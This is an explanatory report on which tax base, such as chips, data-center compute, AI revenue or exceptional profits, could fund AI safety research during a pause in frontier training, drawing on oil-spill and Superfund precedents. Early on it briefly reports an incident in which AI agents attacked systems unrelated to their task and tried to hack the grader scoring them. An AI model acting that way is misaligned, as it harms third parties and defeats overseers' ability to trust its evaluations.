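# Which tax base should fund AI safety research during a pause in frontier training?

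## What would the levy pay for, and what would a pause stop?

Frontier training means building AI models more capable than any that exist, and it includes both the very large training runs and the experiments that lead up to them. AI safety research tries to make such models less likely to cause harm by studying how they behave, why they sometimes pursue goals their developers never intended, and how people can keep control of them. Since 2023 researchers, and more recently the heads of AI companies, have proposed slowing or pausing frontier training so that safety research can catch up. No pause is in force as of December 2026. If governments did order one, the research would need money, and a levy on the AI industry is one way to raise it. The levy base, meaning whatever the levy is charged on, could be sales of advanced chips, data-center computing, AI product revenue or exceptional profits.

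The case for slowing AI development has changed since 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense then because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from such weak models. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. Part of the evidence is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them.

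### Who pays for safety research now

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute, the processing work its AI chips do, among inference (running finished models for customers), capability research and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so a chip-hour used for one is unavailable to the others. Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

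That 6 percent of research compute is worth about $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year if research takes between half and three quarters of Anthropic's compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts the company's spending on computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The share that goes to research is less clear. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. The dollar estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one week to a whole year, accepts the company's own view of what counts as safety, and leaves out salaries.

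Outside the companies, a handful of foundations supply much of the money. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers from mid-2026, lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as the largest by far, with its AI safety giving set to more than double this year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026, an increase of $177 million in about six months. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. If Longview keeps up that pace, these three funders would together account for nearly $500 million this year. Coefficient should give more than Longview if the bulletin's ranking is right, which would put the total above $800 million. The OpenAI Foundation would add to that, though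 its planned $1 billion for 2026 covers all its causes, including life sciences. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and some grants appear under two names.

Public spending on AI safety is harder to add up, and there seems to be no consolidated figure for it. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has committed $250 million to British AI safety research over five years, as Dina reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (2026). This is a company's contribution rather than public spending. It amounts to $50 million a year of computing time through Nvidia's own cloud partners, and in mid-October the parties had yet to agree on anything.

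Some of this money might not survive a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and describes a business plan that depends on using AI to build better AI. A paused Anthropic would still owe the $800 billion but would have lost much of the growth that was going to cover it, which could put its safety budget at risk. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, so its grants could shrink along with the company's value. Independence is also a concern, because researchers on a developer's payroll are judging their employer's products.

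A decent argument against a levy is that a pause on frontier research frees chips, and a regulator could require developers to use some of them for safety research. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to alignment work in 2023, and in 2024 Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety; Gan cites both. Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, expects its compute split to shift if the industry coordinates on pacing. But such a rule would keep the research inside the companies. It wouldn't pay a university group's salaries or rent chips for a government institute, which is where a levy makes most sense.

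This section uses two reference targets for the levy, $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Foundations look likely to give about $1 billion in 2026, so a levy that raised the same amount would roughly double the money available outside the companies. FAR.AI, a safety lab, raised over $30 million in commitments over 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). If that is about one year's budget, $1 billion would fund about thirty such labs and $10 billion more than three hundred. There are probably not enough trained people for three hundred, so most of the larger sum would have to go to computing. Ten billion dollars is also close to what the one-third call would cost a single large developer. On the assumptions above, a third of Anthropic's research compute costs $7 billion to $10 billion.

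Both targets look modest compared with the spending that economic modeling supports. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios modeled, even if people alive today give no weight to future generations. That is about $300 billion a year for the United States, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*. Jones's result depends on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured at close to that scale.

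### What the 2026 tax proposals would fund

Gan notes that Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, should pay for safety research. No levy in force or proposed in 2026 appears to set money aside for this research.

The US proposals mostly address the worry that AI will take people's jobs, rather than AI safety. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes the main ones. Senator Ron Wyden's draft tax on data-center operators would give priority to people whom AI harms economically, though he asked for comments on how to use the money. Revenue from Representative Andrea Salinas's tax on data centers' electricity (H.R. 10102) could go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous-waste cleanup and infrastructure. Representative Greg Casar's bill (H.R. 10044) would pay into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration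 and for job programs. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill (S. 4825) would give the proceeds to Americans directly or "in such manner as Congress may provide."

Less developed proposals follow the same pattern. Senator Elizabeth Warren would invest the proceeds of an AI tax in workers, and Amodei has floated a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use for redistribution (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed a tax to finance a sovereign wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly proposed an industry contribution to a fund for workers (Bloomberg Government, *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026). President Trump hinted in July at a public "contribution" from AI companies but gave few details (Chow, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, 2026).

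A few of these texts could allow spending on safety research. Casar's list of job programs includes scientific research, so an administrator could conceivably pay safety researchers from the fund, though nothing in the list suggests this use. Sanders's wording would let Congress choose almost any use. The closest thing to an argument for the earmark comes from academics. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the funding of regulatory capacity, especially AI oversight, as one of three strong reasons to tax the sector. Oversight and safety research overlap, since both involve testing models, but a budget for inspectors would mainly pay for finding problems, and research into fixing them would need other funding.

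### Following one dollar through the industry

When a customer spends a dollar on an AI model, through a subscription or by the token (the small piece of text in which developers measure use), the dollar goes first to the model developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Given You's figure of nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, roughly 59 cents of the dollar goes to computing, much of it to the companies that own the data centers. This is an average over the whole business, and it includes computing used to train new models rather than serve the customer. The data-center owner, often a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, pays for power, buildings and above all chips. The chip designer, usually Nvidia, pays a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them.

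The data-center owner buys the chips up front and recovers the cost over several years by renting them out, so investors' money pays for chips long before customers' money does. This timing matters for a levy because each tax base captures spending at a different stage.

A chip levy applies when the designer sells to the data-center owner, at the start of the chip's working life. The data-center owner, or the developer renting the machines, pays a levy on computing for as long as the chips run. A revenue levy applies at the last sale, from developer to customer. A levy on exceptional profits applies at any stage where a company earns more than it needed to make the investment worthwhile.

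At present, the profit from AI is mostly upstream of the model developers. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits from selling AI infrastructure and distributing AI products, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Mowshowitz disagrees about Anthropic and attributes its huge reported loss to an accounting revaluation of notes. Even on that reading, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was only 11 percent in the third quarter.

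Some companies cover several links in the supply chain. Google designs AI chips, owns data centers and sells its own models, so some of the sales that would occur between separate companies never take place. A levy on sales would need a rule for transfers within a corporate group, and the Casar bill does cover certain transactions between affiliated companies.

### Three kinds of pause

People use the word "pause" for quite different things. The versions below run from mildest to strictest.

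| Activity | Narrow pause | Broad pause | Pause with a chip halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Smaller frontier experiments | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Safety research | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Selling and running existing models | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Selling and installing new advanced AI chips | Continues | Continues | Stops |

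The difference between a narrow and a broad pause is larger than it looks, because much AI progress comes from experiments on algorithms and data, which a narrow pause would allow to continue. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research goes on would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat understates the delay. If the estimate is anywhere near right, a narrow pause would have very little effect on the industry's finances and give safety researchers very little time.

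A broad pause needs a clear line between frontier research and safety research, and nobody has one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts any computing that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard. Under their strict definition, a pause would stop some safety projects, and a levy might raise money for research that the pause forbids. A looser definition would let developers continue frontier research by labeling it safety research.

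Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity, which suggests that chips freed from research would soon be serving customers. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that leased infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change. Dean and Larsen work through an example of a slowdown short of a pause, in which they assume that capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a developer's compute while customers' share rises from about a fifth to 51 percent. A levy on computing would lose little revenue if the freed chips were switched to serving customers, but a lot if they stayed idle.

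### Where talk of a slowdown stands

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Amodei published his essay in September, and within days the leaders of other large AI companies joined the call for a slowdown, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

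They support less than a pause. By "pacing," Amodei means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and let outsiders check, and he explicitly excludes halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might get there first. The support is also conditional. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a promise to accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally and to do the rest only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has since gone a little further, with an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research and a six-week delay to one training run.

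According to Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026), President Trump resisted the September calls. But the White House has backed some outside scrutiny. Its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence calls for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, as Amodei notes in the November essay. Meanwhile, development has sped up. Anthropic was building its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an independent monitoring group's analysis in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

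Lifland wants something much closer to a broad pause. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail, and then slowly. He also expects the work to take longer. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. On Amodei's timeline, the levy could be a temporary charge on an industry still benefiting from its recent growth, but on Lifland's it would have to raise money for much longer from companies with no stronger models to sell.

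## What makes one tax base better than another for this purpose?

Because the levy may have to fund research for many years, it needs to raise steady money from an industry that governments have just told to stop part of its work. Most proposals for taxing AI have other aims, so the usual arguments about them only partly apply. The most important tests are how much the levy would raise during a pause, how easily firms could evade it, whether it needs other countries to join in, and what it would encourage firms and governments to do.

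A tax could raise a very different amount during a pause than it would today, because some of the activities that seem most natural to tax would have stopped. Steady revenue also matters, because a university group can't offer three-year contracts on income that might halve next year.

Evasion means owing less tax without changing the underlying activity, for example by relabeling AI servers as ordinary ones or routing a sale through an affiliate. It is easiest when officials can't measure the tax base themselves. Utilities already meter electricity, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that separating the AI share is much harder. For instance, a search engine's servers produce results that indirectly become training data.

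A country can tax an activity on its own if that activity can't easily move abroad. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), an economist's newsletter essay, predicts that a US-only tax on compute would push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap power and lower taxes. During a pause there would be no frontier runs to move, but data centers abroad could still serve American customers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing tokens, partly addresses this by proposing to collect the tax at the point of sale, so that it applies where people use AI rather than where the servers are.

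The last test is how a tax changes what firms do, even when they pay it in full. The test also applies to governments. A finance ministry that relied on a training levy would have a reason to end the pause early, and one that relied on a tax on chatbot sales would have a reason to let existing models spread as widely as possible.

### Raising money and discouraging an activity

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a 2026 commentary for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel describe a conflict in most AI tax proposals. A tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, so a tax that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI down much.

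A low tax and a high tax can raise the same revenue while reducing the taxed activity by very different amounts. Suppose customers buy 100 units of something when there is no tax, and each dollar of tax per unit reduces sales by one. A $10 tax leaves 90 sales and raises $900, while a $90 tax raises the same amount but leaves only 10 sales. Revenue peaks at a tax of $50, which halves sales.

A pause mostly removes the conflict between discouraging an activity and raising revenue from it, because the ban already deters frontier training. The government doesn't need to tax training as well, so it can tax whatever firms will keep doing anyway, and the less the tax changes their behavior, the better. Some governments might also want people to use existing models less, but that is a separate policy and would reduce research funding.

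A tax on training would raise little money during a pause, almost by definition. Gordon and Patel note that a tax on training compute also discourages the training that makes models better, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Efficiency also shrinks the base of a tax on the computing behind everyday use. *Position* points out that if a developer finds a way to produce the same thousand tokens with half the arithmetic, the tax per token halves although customers get just as much.

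A tax on training data is the extreme case. One design that circulated in 2023 multiplies a tax rate by the bytes of training data and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model. Large general models therefore owe far more than small specialized ones. At a rate that charges $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images owes 73 cents. The tax was meant to slow the development of the most general models, and safety research was one possible use of the money.

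A training tax would raise almost nothing in a broad pause and a little in a narrow one. If the largest legal run had a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data in the $1 billion example, the tax on it would be a hundredth as much, or $10 million, and developers would have to do a hundred such runs a year to reach the lower reference target of $1 billion. The tax could pay for research during a pause only if the government started collecting it years earlier and saved the proceeds. Advance notice of the tax would also tempt developers to train as much as possible before it began, which is a bad thing to encourage just before a pause.

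### Who ends up paying

A company that pays a tax may pass it on to customers through higher prices. The share passed on is called pass-through, and in a competitive market it is larger when sellers can cut back more easily than buyers can. The textbook formula is *s* / (*s* + *d*), where *s* is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1 percent and *d* is the percentage by which demand falls. If *s* is 3 and *d* is 1, customers bear three quarters of the tax.

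A pause would change these numbers. Data-center owners have already paid for their chips, so for a while they would keep running them at any price that covers electricity and upkeep. Supply would hardly respond to price, so *s* would be close to zero and the owners would bear most of a levy on computing. This is especially likely in a pause with a chip halt, when nobody could add chips. Owners would bear less of a levy that lasted many years, because they would replace fewer chips as the old ones wore out.

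Market power also affects who bears a tax. A monopolist with constant costs and a straight-line demand curve passes on exactly half of a tax on each unit and absorbs the rest. Nvidia has competitors, so this case is only an illustration, but it suggests that some of a chip levy could come out of the designer's profits.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* treats passing a tax on to customers as acceptable, even useful, when the tax is meant to discourage something, because higher prices reduce demand. When a tax is meant only to raise money, this is a drawback because the tax base shrinks as customers leave.

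A legislature also has to choose whether an excise tax, meaning a tax on a particular good, is a fixed charge per unit or a percentage of the price. The choice matters more than usual in AI because prices can fall so fast. Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $10, so a levy of 50 cents and a levy of 5 percent raise the same amount. If the price drops to $2, the fixed charge becomes a quarter of the price, while the percentage levy raises only 10 cents, and use would have to grow fivefold to make up the loss.

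Buyers can reduce what they owe under a fixed charge per chip by buying fewer, faster chips, so a sensible law would charge by the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip's computing power as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. A tax set as a percentage of the price gives sellers a reason to understate the chip's price and charge more for the cables, software or support sold with it.

### Taxing goods that firms use to make other goods

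Economists have a standard objection to taxing chips or computing at all, which comes from Diamond and Mirrlees's 1971 paper *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*. The paper shows that a government free to tax final goods as it likes should not tax intermediate goods, the ones firms buy to make other things.

A bookkeeping firm that can process a client's accounts with $100 of AI computing or $110 of staff time will choose the computing. If the government puts a $20 tax on computing, the firm will switch to staff. The job will then use $10 more of the economy's resources than necessary, and the government will collect nothing. A tax on the client's bill would have raised money without changing how the firm does the work. Diamond and Mirrlees reason that, where firms earn no pure profit, a tax on an intermediate good must show up in final prices. The government could therefore tax the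 final goods directly, which would avoid the waste without raising prices any further. *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a simpler model where one sector supplies another.

Economic Forces argues that a tax on compute would increase costs in drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and the many other fields that use it. The essay also argues that the tax probably wouldn't bring in enough to be worth the trouble, and quotes the economist Anton Korinek saying that it "would raise a little bit of money."

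But safety research needs far less money than the payments to the whole population that the essay considers, which would take very high rates. The essay rightly says that the waste from a tax grows with the square of the rate, which favors a small levy. Assume a base of $100 billion a year and buyers who cut their purchases by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in price. A 1 percent levy would then raise about $1 billion and waste about $5 million, while a 10 percent levy would raise about $9 billion and waste about $500 million. These figures assume competitive prices. Where sellers already charge well above cost, customers are already buying too little, and each lost sale wastes more. Even so, the production argument looks like a minor worry for a levy that raises $1 billion and a real one at $10 billion.

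The theorem also has assumptions that fit AI badly. Diamond and Mirrlees call the absence of profits in private industry "a critical assumption," and the chip business is extremely profitable. They assume that the government can tax every kind of final sale, but a US levy on sales to American consumers would miss everyone who uses American models abroad. Their discussion of trade also supports taxing exports. They say a country with a monopoly position should exploit it if it is indifferent to everyone else's welfare, though they don't recommend such indifference. Jacquet and Lehmann also question the result, arguing that AI and robotics can shift incomes before any tax or benefit applies, but their concern is income distribution, which has less to do with funding research.

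The most important exception here is harm. Diamond and Mirrlees assume that producers do not harm consumers, and economists since Arthur Pigou in 1920 have argued that a tax should make people pay for the damage they do to others. If the bookkeeper's $100 of computing also did $15 of damage to strangers, its true cost would be $115 and the switch to staff would be right. Murty (2018), in *Some principles for corrective taxation of externalities in a second-best world*, analyzes such taxes within the Diamond and Mirrlees framework. So the case for taxing compute depends a lot on whether the computing that continues during a pause does harm.

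### Capital, consumption and rent

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, sort the main AI tax proposals by what they amount to economically. They distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is what investors need to put up the money, from economic rent, which is any return above that. Suppose investors need 8 percent a year to build a data center. If a project would earn 9 percent, a tax that takes two percentage points of the return stops it. If it would earn 30 percent, the government could take half of the 22 points above the normal return and investors would still build the data center.

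Applied to the possible bases for a levy, with sales to businesses separated from sales to consumers, their categories look like this:

| Levy base | What it amounts to | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of advanced chips | A tax on capital | Buying chips |
| Data-center computing | A tax on capital | Running chips and, over time, replacing them |
| AI services sold to consumers | A tax on consumption | Consumer use |
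| AI services sold to businesses | A tax on a good used in production | Using AI to make other things |
| Exceptional profits | A tax on rent | Very little, if the profit really is rent |

For today's economy, *The future of tax policy* (2026) recommends taxing AI services when people consume them. It would keep taxes on compute mostly for a distant future in which AI systems own and reinvest most of the economy's wealth, and it compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. It would also exempt businesses from a token tax so that the cost doesn't pile up along the supply chain. The exemption is sound economics, but it would remove most of the base if businesses buy most AI services.

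Korinek and Lockwood study how to fund government in general, and they explicitly leave out taxes meant to reduce harm, including existential risk. Korinek is also an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which would pay several of these taxes, though the company had no say in the work. Korinek and Lockwood's strongest objection to taxing compute is that it slows investment in AI. Governments that had just paused frontier training would probably mind this less than most, although they might still regret losing medical or scientific uses.

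Taxing something in fixed supply, such as land, distorts nothing, because the owner can't respond by making less of it. During a chip halt, the world's stock of AI chips would be almost as fixed, so a levy on their use would behave much like a tax on economic rent. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that heavy taxes on things that only look fixed in the short run cause damage later. Investors who expected a halt followed by a heavy levy would buy fewer chips beforehand. That might be welcome if the aim is to have less computing power available when training resumes.

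Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, adds that taxes on capital are common whatever the theory recommends, and suggests this is because they help persuade people that the economic system is legitimate. A levy on the AI industry could have the same appeal, since the industry would be responsible for a danger serious enough to justify a pause.

### Should the people who create the risk pay?

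Another principle is that whoever creates a risk should pay to manage it, which is an argument from responsibility instead of efficiency. The US Superfund taxes on oil and chemical companies, which help pay to clean up toxic waste, roughly follow this principle. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* applies it to AI oversight, arguing that private firms should help fund their regulators because they collect the gains from frontier development while everyone else shares the risk of catastrophe. Tobacco companies already help fund their regulator through fees to the US Food and Drug Administration. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, has at most $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, about a hundredth of the lower reference target.

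The principle works well for frontier training, but during a pause nobody is training frontier models, so the money has to come from people doing something else.

A tax on chatbot use would fall on people who contribute little to the risk. Someone who asks an existing model to fix a spreadsheet doesn't make a future model more likely to escape human control. Customers' money did help pay for the next model before the pause, and savings from sales during the pause could finance a rush when it ends, but this link is a fairly weak basis for a charge. There is still some case for charging users, because existing models can also do damage and part of the research would study them. A better argument for taxing AI sales may be that sellers benefit, since a pause protects today's leading models from being overtaken and the research is supposed to make their successors safe enough to sell.

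Chip buyers bear more responsibility, at least in a narrow or broad pause, because the chips they install add directly to the risk that the researchers are trying to reduce. Those chips would still be there when the pause ended, and a bigger stock would let developers train much bigger models on the first day. A drug company that buys chips to screen molecules adds less to the risk than a frontier developer does, but a flat rate per chip would tax their chips equally. In a pause with a chip halt, there would be no buyers to tax.

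Data centers impose costs on surrounding communities, such as higher electricity bills, and Ramzanali lists making operators pay for these costs as one purpose of an AI tax. But they are a better reason to tax operators for power lines than for research into deceptive models.

The risk also doesn't grow in proportion to use, as pollution roughly does. A thousand cars emit about a thousand times as much as one, so a fuel tax can charge each driver a fair share. But the first company to train a model at a new level of capability adds far more danger than the fifth to reach that level, and no rate per chip-hour or per token reflects that difference. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also concedes that the probability and cost of a catastrophe are inherently speculative, so nobody could say what the correct rate is anyway.

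The few companies that trained the current frontier models are the closest thing to the polluter, and a government could charge them for that training. They couldn't avoid the charge by changing their behavior, since the training is already done. Korinek and Lockwood discuss a similar one-time tax on existing wealth. Such a tax doesn't distort behavior if nobody anticipated it and nobody expects another, but it looks like expropriation, and firms tend not to believe it won't be repeated. Here that doubt could be useful, because a developer that expected another charge would think harder before restarting frontier training. The bigger problem is that the charge raises money only once. Funding five years of research would take about $5 billion up front at $1 billion a year, or about $50 billion at $10 billion a year, from companies that had just lost their main source of growth.

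## What did earlier levies on oil, chemicals and phone services raise?

AI safety research needs funding every year, and the United States has decades of experience with levies meant to fund a single purpose indefinitely. It has taxed oil to pay for spills, oil and chemicals to clean up toxic waste, and phone service to connect rural and low-income households. It also taxed ozone-depleting chemicals while a treaty was phasing them out, which is probably the closest precedent for taxing an industry during a pause. All of these levies had problems, but each has a way to sustain revenue that an AI levy could copy.

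### Oil spills: a reserve that outgrew its tax

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for federal work on oil spills and compensates some of the people a spill harms. Congress set it up in 1986, but the tax that funds it only took effect in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The fund provides money immediately, and the government then tries to recover it from the company responsible for the spill.

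The oil spill tax is a fixed charge on each barrel of domestic crude oil and imported petroleum. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) gives the rate as 5 cents from 1990, 8 cents under a 2008 law and 9 cents from 2017. At $70 a barrel, 9 cents is about 0.13 percent of the price. Congress never linked the rate to inflation, and 5 cents in 1990 bought about as much as 12 cents did in 2025, so the 9-cent rate was lower in real terms than the original.

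Congress has repeatedly let the oil spill tax expire, though the oil business kept going throughout. The tax ended in December 1994 and came back in 2006. Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* describes a two-month gap at the start of 2018. The tax lapsed again for all of 2019 and most recently expired on December 31, 2025. In *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026), the IRS told refiners and importers to leave out the 9 cents for all of 2026 unless Congress changed the law, which it doesn't appear to have done. Altogether the tax has been off for about 13 of the 37 years since it began.

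Deborah Gordon, a tax specialist at the accounting firm KPMG, told Argus Media that Congress was very unlikely to revive the tax retroactively for those years, because refiners and importers usually pass it on to customers and can't go back and charge for fuel they have already sold.

The Superfund tax applies to the same barrels as the spill tax. It was about 17 cents a barrel and raised $904.8 million in the year to September 2024, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's budget request, *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). At 9 cents a barrel, the spill tax would have raised a little under $500 million, so a year's lapse costs the fund about that much.

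The fund's balance rose from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, an average increase of about $500 million a year. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the worst spill in US history, barely slowed this growth because BP and the other responsible companies paid roughly $67 billion themselves. By 2024 the fund was earning $362 million a year in interest, more than it was spending. Using a slightly different measure, the fiscal 2027 budget (White House, 2026) reports a balance of $10.4 billion in September 2025 and projects $11 billion two years later.

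A levy on AI could build up a reserve in the same way while the industry is still growing, to be spent when revenue falls during a pause. The fund's interest in 2024 was about 3.8 percent of its balance. At that return, a reserve of about $4.5 billion would pay out $1 billion a year for five years, and one of $45 billion would pay out $10 billion a year. Funding research from interest alone would take a reserve of about $26 billion for $1 billion a year, or $260 billion for $10 billion a year.

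A reserve takes time to build. At the oil fund's pace of $500 million a year, saving $4.5 billion would take nine years. If a pause came after two years, the reserve would hold about $1 billion, enough for one year at the lower target. A levy raising $2.2 billion a year would reach $4.5 billion in about two years, but governments would have to start charging it before they had decided on a pause.

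A large reserve also weakens the case for the tax that built it. The Congressional Research Service notes that, given the size of the balance, some may see no need to extend the tax, while others may want to spend the revenue on other priorities. People would make both arguments about an AI reserve, probably more strongly, because they can see that oil spills happen, whereas a fund for a pause that no government has agreed to would look unneeded.

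The law makes at most $150 million a year available without a further vote, and Congress decides on the rest each year. That limit is 15 percent of the lower reference target. A research reserve would need much larger automatic payments, or laboratories would depend on an annual budget negotiation even when the reserve already held the money.

The oil tax also does not apply to some of the oil whose spills the fund covers. The fund can pay to clean up oil "of any kind or in any form," but the tax applies only to crude oil as the tax code defines it. In 2011 the IRS decided that this definition excludes oil-sands crude, a tarry oil that Canada exports in large amounts. The fund also covers spills from cargo ships, which pay nothing into it, according to Argus Media. Members of Congress have introduced bills to tax oil-sands crude, but none has become law.

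An AI levy could easily have the same mismatch. If the law listed the taxed chips and developers then moved to a new kind of processor, the research would still have to cover models running on untaxed hardware. The oil-sands gap has stayed open for 15 years even though everyone involved knows about it, so it seems wise to let an agency update the list without waiting for Congress.

### Superfund: several taxes for one purpose

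Superfund matters most at toxic waste sites where the polluter has gone bankrupt or can't be found. Congress created it in 1980 and paid for it with taxes on crude oil, imported petroleum and 42 chemicals used to make many others. In 1986 it added taxes on corporate income and on imported chemicals made from those 42.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) gives the rates just before the taxes expired at the end of 1995. The tax on petroleum was 9.7 cents a barrel, and the tax on the chemicals ranged from 22 cents to $4.87 a ton. The corporate tax was 0.12 percent of a company's annual taxable income above $2 million, calculated under an alternative set of tax rules, so a company with $100 million of such income owed $117,600. Any company above that threshold owed the tax, even if it had never handled a hazardous substance.

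Having several tax bases reduces the damage if one of them shrinks. A bad year for chemical plants might be an ordinary year for oil refineries, and a general tax on company profits depends on neither industry in particular. But having several bases didn't help Superfund when Congress let all of its taxes expire on the same day. Under the old law, the chemical tax could apply only while the petroleum tax did. By 2003 the program had spent everything the taxes had raised. After that it relied mostly on general tax revenue, and by the time the taxes returned, 49 cleanup projects were waiting for money, according to the EPA.

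The chemical taxes came back in July 2022 at twice their old rates, and the petroleum tax in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel. Congress didn't revive the tax on corporate income. The petroleum rate now rises with inflation and doesn't expire, while the chemical taxes run until the end of 2031. Congress also allowed the program to borrow from the Treasury until 2032 against its future receipts, which would let it start work before the money arrived.

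Bogardus and Borst (2024) reported in *Superfund tax shortfall* that the new taxes raised less than half of what the government expected in their first full comparison. The table compares collections with the forecasts in successive budget requests. The petroleum tax applied for only nine months of the first year, and the 2025 collections aren't divided between the two taxes.

| Year to September | Chemicals | Petroleum | Total |
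|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $473 million of $1,690 million forecast | $732 million of $858 million forecast | $1,205 million of $2,548 million forecast |
| 2024 | $557 million of $1,150 million forecast | $905 million of $1,020 million forecast | $1,462 million of $2,170 million forecast |
| 2025 | $697 million forecast | $895 million forecast | $1,607 million of $1,592 million forecast |

The chemical taxes caused most of the shortfall, raising 28 percent of their forecast in the first year while the petroleum tax raised 85 percent of its own. Barrels are easy to count, and refiners were already paying the spill tax on them. Chemical importers have to work out whether a product contains enough of the taxed raw materials to be taxed itself. The 2021 law lowered that threshold from 50 percent of the product's weight or value to 20 percent, which brought in many more products. Companies often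 don't know exactly what is in the goods they import. Smith and Cortright, in *Complexities of the Superfund Excise Taxes Require IRS Guidance*, warned that an importer who paid the tax on a doubtful product to be safe could be at a disadvantage against competitors who didn't.

Officials and trade groups gave Bogardus and Borst other explanations. The Treasury said forecasts for new taxes are often wrong until there is a year of real data. Jennifer Gibson of the Alliance for Chemical Distribution suggested some importers may have given up certain products because the tax was too much trouble, but she hadn't heard of any members changing their business to avoid it.

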